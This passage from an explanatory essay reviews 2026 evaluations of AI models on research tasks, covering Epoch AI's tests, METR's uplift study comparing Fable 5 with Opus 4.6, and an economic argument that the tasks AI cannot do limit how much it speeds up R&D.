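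Tests on work with less clearly defined goals gave similar results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models averaged 65 percent on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November. The best, Fable 5.2, averaged 82 percent, but no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

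This fits the view of the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who told a machine learning conference in Seoul that AI lacks the creativity to make major breakthroughs in AI research, according to The Information. But given AI's results in mathematics, a general lack of creativity is a poor explanation for its weakness in research. A better explanation is that a proof has a definite goal and a computer can check it, whereas a researcher has to decide which question is worth asking and whether a small improvement is real. Two tests of research are also too few to show that the weakness will last, especially when scores are rising so quickly.

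AI can speed up invention without doing the most creative part. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a training program run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. However, the task suited AI unusually well because it had a fixed goal and a clear score.

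How much such help speeds up a whole field depends on the work AI can't do. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones reduces the question to the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow down the whole process. By Brooks's arithmetic, if people still do half of the work at their old speed, the project can finish at most twice as fast, however fast the AI is.
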